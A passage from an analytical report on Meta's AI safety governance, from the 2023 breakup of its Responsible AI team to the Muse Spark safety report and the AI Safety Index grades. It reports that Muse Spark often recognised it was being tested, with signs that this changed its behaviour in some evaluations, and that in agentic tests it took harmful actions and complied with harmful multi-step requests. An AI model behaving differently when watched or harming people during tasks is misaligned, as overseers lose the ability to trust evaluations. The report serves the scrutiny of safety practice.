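Carvill also said that Meta continued "to prioritize and invest in safe and responsible AI development". In October, the company had told the summit that it was continuing to invest in the team. Both statements could have been true when Meta made them, since it had not promised to keep the team and its spending on safety may not have fallen. Even so, a government official who read the October statement would reasonably have expected the team to last more than a few weeks. It is not known whether the people who drafted that statement knew about the coming breakup.

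A general shortage of money for AI probably doesn't explain the breakup. On an earnings call in October, Zuckerberg said AI would be Meta's biggest area of investment in 2024, in both engineering and computing resources. The company planned to hire for AI roles and give some other projects less priority. It was spending more on AI when it broke up the team that had examined AI's harms, although most of that team stayed in the part of the company that was growing.

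Bosworth's 2022 plan placed FAIR in Reality Labs Research. In January 2024, Zuckerberg announced that Meta was bringing FAIR and GenAI closer together, but they remained separate organizations. According to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025), FAIR was still separate in May 2025, when Meta split its generative AI organization into an AI products team and AGI Foundations, a new unit for building models. One FAIR team working on multimedia moved to AGI Foundations. The January 2024 change therefore brought Responsible AI's former members closer to FAIR's researchers but did not put them in the same organization.

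### Inside the product team or outside it

A practical argument supports Meta's defense. The developers of a language model choose its training data, write instructions for the people who rate its answers and decide which behavior to reward, often months before release. A safety specialist who takes part in those decisions can prevent a problem that an outside reviewer would find only in the finished model, when it is more expensive to fix and managers may already have set a launch date. Llama 2's developers, for example, made the model's answers safer before release through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples.

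Kashyap Kompella, head of the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, told TechTarget that there was "definitely some logic" in moving ethics staff closer to engineers, because each group would better understand the other's aims and constraints. But he advises his clients to have ethics staff work with engineers during development and a separate group oversee risk, legal matters and compliance. Meta announced the first arrangement but did not say who would provide the separate oversight.

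The separate group matters most when safety and the launch schedule conflict. Suppose a specialist on the GenAI team finds that a chatbot gives worse medical information in Spanish than in English and wants to delay it by a month. The specialist may have to persuade a manager who is responsible for launching it on time and has a say in the specialist's pay. Someone on a central team reports to a different manager and can disagree with less personal risk. A central team can also apply one standard to all products and notice when the same fault appears in several of them.

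When Hao asked Schroepfer why Facebook had created Responsible AI instead of giving the work to existing teams, he said that product teams should take on more of the work as a field matured, but that "the central team is still needed" to keep up with the latest research. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* agrees with the first point but not the second. It argues that a central team is useful while a technology is new, because it can share lessons and set common standards, but that business units can often manage on their own later. The article points to similar moves at Microsoft and Google.

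By either argument, late 2023 seems too early for Meta to have given up a central team for generative AI, which had only just entered its products. A defender of the breakup could answer that GenAI was a central organization for the new technology, and that fairness testing, the older team's specialty, had matured enough for others to take over. This answer is reasonable on expertise, but it does not address independence, because GenAI's main task was to build and release products. Schroepfer's argument does not address independence either, since he valued the central team for its knowledge and did not propose letting it overrule anyone.

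The breakup ended the only central team with broad responsibility for fairness across Meta's AI, though that team had never had a veto in practice. Most of its former members were also likely to work on different things in their new teams. Fairness Flow had mainly been used to test models that classify, rank or recommend, and those models still determined what billions of people saw on Facebook and Instagram. Meta promised continued support across the company, but the reports of the breakup do not name anyone who took charge of testing the older models.

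People without inside knowledge of the decision offered other explanations. Michael Bennett, who leads responsible AI work at Northeastern University, suggested to TechTarget that the team may have needed to contribute more to revenue. He also thought Meta might be preparing for new laws, which would make compliance more urgent than advice from an internal ethics team. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety in October, and European governments were negotiating the EU's AI Act. Bennett's second suggestion fits Business Insider's account of a team already turning toward compliance, but it is still a guess about Meta's motives.

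Alan Pelz-Sharpe of the analyst firm Deep Analysis doubted that any internal arrangement would be enough. He expected companies to put profit ahead of safety unless someone policed AI strongly, because making systems truly safe takes too much time and money. David Evan Harris, who worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team and on Responsible AI between 2018 and 2023, later told a US Senate subcommittee that laws to provide effective guardrails for AI were "urgently needed" (Harris, 2024, *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*).

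### Purple Llama and the work after the breakup

In December 2023, less than three weeks after the news of the breakup, Meta launched Purple Llama, a project offering free safety tools to people who build with language models. One of the first tools, Llama Guard, is a model that checks users' requests and a chatbot's replies for harmful content. Another, CyberSecEval, tests how often a model writes insecure code or complies with requests to help with a cyberattack.

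The project shows that Meta kept producing safety tools after it broke up the team, but it is weak evidence that the move itself worked. Three weeks is too short to design, build and document such tools, so most of the work must have started earlier. Former members of Responsible AI may have contributed, but the launch date does not show whether they did. Meta had also tested and fine-tuned Llama 2 for safety before the breakup, so its model developers did not need the transfer to begin this kind of work.

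The launch of Purple Llama also did not show how much influence safety staff had over Meta's own releases or what Meta required of its own teams. Outside developers could use a Llama model without Llama Guard. Neither the launch nor Carvill's statement provided an example of someone from the old team finding a fault in a GenAI model and getting it fixed, or persuading managers to delay the release. Such an example would be better evidence for Meta's defense.

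## Meta's safety teams since 2025 and how outsiders assess them

In June 2025 Meta brought its AI model, product and research teams together in Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI, heads MSL and became Meta's Chief AI Officer. FAIR joined MSL, so the lab now had the same chief as the people building Meta's AI models and products. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs in MSL, some of them at FAIR. In November Yann LeCun, FAIR's first director, announced that he was leaving to start a company.

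MSL also contains the teams that now do most of Meta's published safety testing. In spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies which of their teams focused primarily on technical safety research, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or studying how models work internally. In its answer, printed in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta named MSL's "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and an AI Security Team but did not mention FAIR.

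Some people at FAIR may still study safety, since the question left out teams with a different main purpose. On an undated research page, Meta describes FAIR's purpose as achieving advanced machine intelligence to "accelerate the potential of future Meta products". The institute also asked how many technical staff each safety team had. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic gave no number, while the Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+".

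### What the Advanced AI Scaling Framework requires

MSL's safety teams work under a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when a model has them. Meta published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026 to replace its earlier Frontier AI Framework. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system.

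Meta lists catastrophic outcomes for each area and the "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. In one scenario, a small group with little expertise learns enough science to carry out a complex chemical or biological procedure. Staff usually test the model without its safeguards and then give it one of three ratings.

| Rating before safeguards | Meaning | What Meta requires |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; release only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
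| High | Release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Release only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Release allowed |

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating. After staff add and test safeguards, the two executives can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report, with its test results and reasons, for each new frontier model.

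On paper, this gives safety staff more influence than Responsible AI had. Product teams could ignore Fairness Flow, whereas Meta must add safeguards before release if a model is rated "high". But the Chief AI Officer, who makes the final decision, also runs the organization that builds the models and so is not independent of the launch. Meta describes other checks, including a mandatory risk review for launches across the company, an internal governance team and board oversight of compliance. In describing them, it does not say who would prevail if reviewers disagreed with the Chief AI Officer.

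The framework also covers different harms from those Responsible AI studied. To qualify, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, unachievable with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A speech recognizer that makes more mistakes for some speakers would not meet these criteria. Meta leaves such problems to its other safety and integrity processes.

### The Muse Spark report

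Meta applied the new framework to Muse Spark, the language model behind its Meta AI assistant. MSL's two safety teams wrote the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026. They rated the model "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. It had done substantially better than human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and the teams could not rule out that it would help someone make a weapon. They rated the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control "moderate or lower".

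Meta trained the assistant to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse. It then lowered the chemical and biological rating to "moderate or lower". The assistant refused 98.0% of requests in one biology test, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison may favor Meta, because the teams tested the finished Meta AI product but reached the competing models through developer interfaces, which left out any extra protections in those companies' own apps.

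Reports on the 2023 breakup give no example of safety staff getting a fault in a model fixed before release. Muse Spark comes close to being one, although Meta is the only source for it. Meta had already given early versions to a small share of users, after a preliminary assessment and with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognized that it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only for the test. Meta found that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from internal ones. Follow-up work found signs that this suspicion affected behavior in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release.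 The teams acknowledged that behavioral tests alone could not rule out a model clever enough to make an evaluation look credible.

The model also did badly in several tests of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In one test it took harmful actions in 47.7% of runs, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. In another it complied with 26.0% of harmful multi-step requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta regarded such results as a baseline for future products, because Meta AI did not yet give the model the access to outside tools that most of these attacks need. That defense will not work for an agent, which has such access. *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue*, an article by The Information, describes an extensive effort to make one safe before release.

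A shorter public summary, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), makes stronger claims than the full report. It states that Meta's evaluations "confirm" that the model lacks the autonomy needed for loss of control, and omits the initial "high" rating and Apollo's finding. It also claims that Muse Spark is "at the frontier" in avoiding ideological bias, a subject that had shaped Meta's bias work since 2018. The full report gives no figures for its tests against Meta's ordinary content rules, so outsiders cannot check that part of the assessment.

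### The Virtue AI hires

In June 2026 Meta tried to strengthen its safety staff by hiring people from Virtue AI, a startup that had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. The recruits included three of Virtue's co-founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, according to 전 (2026) in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, on the Korean news site iNews24. Song, a Berkeley professor known for work on AI safety and security, became Meta's vice president of AI research, according to Hale (2026) in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, on TechRadar.

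Gold (2026) reported for Semafor in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that by October 2 Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the startup. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". He added that MSL remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk.

Neither article names the people who left. Gold's wording suggests that the whole group went but does not establish whether Song, who had a senior research post, was among them. Stone's explanation is too general to show whether the two sides disagreed about safety or something else. At the least, Meta lost specialists in AI security about three months after recruiting them, while it was preparing to release agents.

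### How the AI Safety Index works

The *AI Safety Index* is the most detailed regular comparison of Meta's safety practices with those of its competitors. Its July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, before Meta hired anyone from Virtue AI. They used company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Meta and four others answered.

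Seven outside experts then graded the evidence. Each gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, following written grading standards, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

| Domain | Indicators | Meta | Anthropic (ranked first) |
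|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | D+ | B+ |

Meta received an F (0.65) in the first edition, in December 2024. It rose to a D (1.10) in December 2025 and a D+ (1.32) in July 2026, just above the 1.3 minimum for that grade.

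Meta also climbed from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, partly because its competitors declined. xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all fell below the D they had received in December 2025. Meta is still well behind Google DeepMind, which came third with a score of 2.01.

### Why the grade rose and what held it down

Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-. The experts praised the new framework's "strong threat modeling" and noted that Meta had run more internal and external tests than before. They still found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate and wanted measurable thresholds. The framework's ratings depend on the phrase "substantially contribute", which it does not quantify.

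They also criticized Meta for weakening its commitment to stop development. According to the Future of Life Institute, the previous framework's instruction was "Stop" for a critical-risk model and "Do not release" for a high-risk one. These are now "Develop with mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". If testers judge safeguards strictly, the two versions may often lead to the same decision, since a high-risk model still cannot be released until its risk has fallen. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because under a rule to stop, those who want to continue must justify doing so. Meta announced the new wording on the same day as its findings on Muse Spark, a model rated "high" before safeguards. It must have been assessing the model and revising the rule at about the same time, though that does not show that one led to the other.

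Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. One expert called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding, and the institute's summary also mentions incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. The institute had added two indicators to this domain, on serious incidents and military use, so the experts considered evidence that earlier editions had not collected in the same way. The lower grade therefore does not necessarily mean that Meta's conduct got worse.

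Whistleblowing drew the sharpest criticism. The institute rated Meta's written policy 4.7 out of 10, not far below Anthropic's 5.7, and gave it high marks for covering reports about AI safety. But the experts found Meta's conduct did not match the policy. Their main example was Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook and author of the critical memoir *Careless People*. Meta won an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. An employee in MSL who knew of her case could reasonably hesitate before speaking out, even though it did not arise from a report about AI safety.

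The policy scored zero on two points that matter to such an employee. These were whether it states that nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent reports about safety, and whether it provides a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Meta is developing a procedure for reporting breaches of the framework, but those reports would go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the internal governance team. An employee who believed that the Chief AI Officer had wrongly approved a model would therefore be reporting it partly to that officer.

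Meta received its only F in existential safety, which concerns extreme risks from future AI. Asked in the survey for a plan to keep advanced AI controllable and safe, Meta cited the framework. The institute did not accept this as a strategy, though the experts noted that the company had begun to engage with the subject.

### Whether FAIR counts towards the grade

FAIR's work could affect the index most directly through the indicator for technical safety research in the existential safety domain. This indicator counts publications on subjects such as interpretability, oversight of advanced models and dangerous capabilities. The totals from 2023 to May 2026 were 46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI and nine for Meta. Five of Meta's nine came out in 2024, one in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026.

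The grading sheet counts papers by company, so it does not show whether any of Meta's nine came from FAIR. A FAIR paper on detecting deception in a model would fit the definition. FACET and HolisticBias, the fairness datasets by FAIR researchers, would probably not qualify, because the indicator covers only extreme risks.

Even a large increase in FAIR's safety research would change the overall grade only slightly. If experts gave equal weight to all four indicators in the domain, safety research would determine a quarter of that domain's score, or one twenty-fourth of the total. Readers can therefore learn very little from the index about the quality of FAIR's research, most of which is outside its scope.

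The institute's assessment also cannot show how many people work on safety at Meta or whether they have ever stopped a release. The institute relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose and assumes that their official reports are true. Meta's Muse Spark report gave the experts more to assess, so part of the company's improvement may reflect better disclosure. The survey still left gaps in what Meta disclosed. Meta described its framework as "substantially implemented" but did not list the missing parts, although the survey gave it the chance to do so.

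Comparisons over time also need caution because the institute has changed its indicators and panel since the first edition. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, joined the panel in 2026. The institute that publishes the grades is also an advocate. It organized the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. Readers who think fears about superintelligence are exaggerated could reasonably discount that indicator and the existential safety grade, but the low grade for current harms depends much less on the institute's views about superintelligence.

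### Automated reviews and outside auditors

The index focuses on advanced models, while most changes to Facebook and Instagram go through Meta's ordinary product reviews. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, which would identify risks and set conditions for launch. Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

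Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". Automation could free reviewers from routine cases and apply the same rules to every team. But it depends on identifying routine cases correctly, and a harmful change can look minor in a questionnaire written by the team that wants to launch it. The framework describes mandatory launch reviews but does not specify whether people or software carry them out.

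Outside auditors may soon examine some of Meta's controls. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Meta already has internal safety teams, so the auditor is the more important part of the commitment for it. The index's experts had asked the company in July to establish a way of auditing its framework. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
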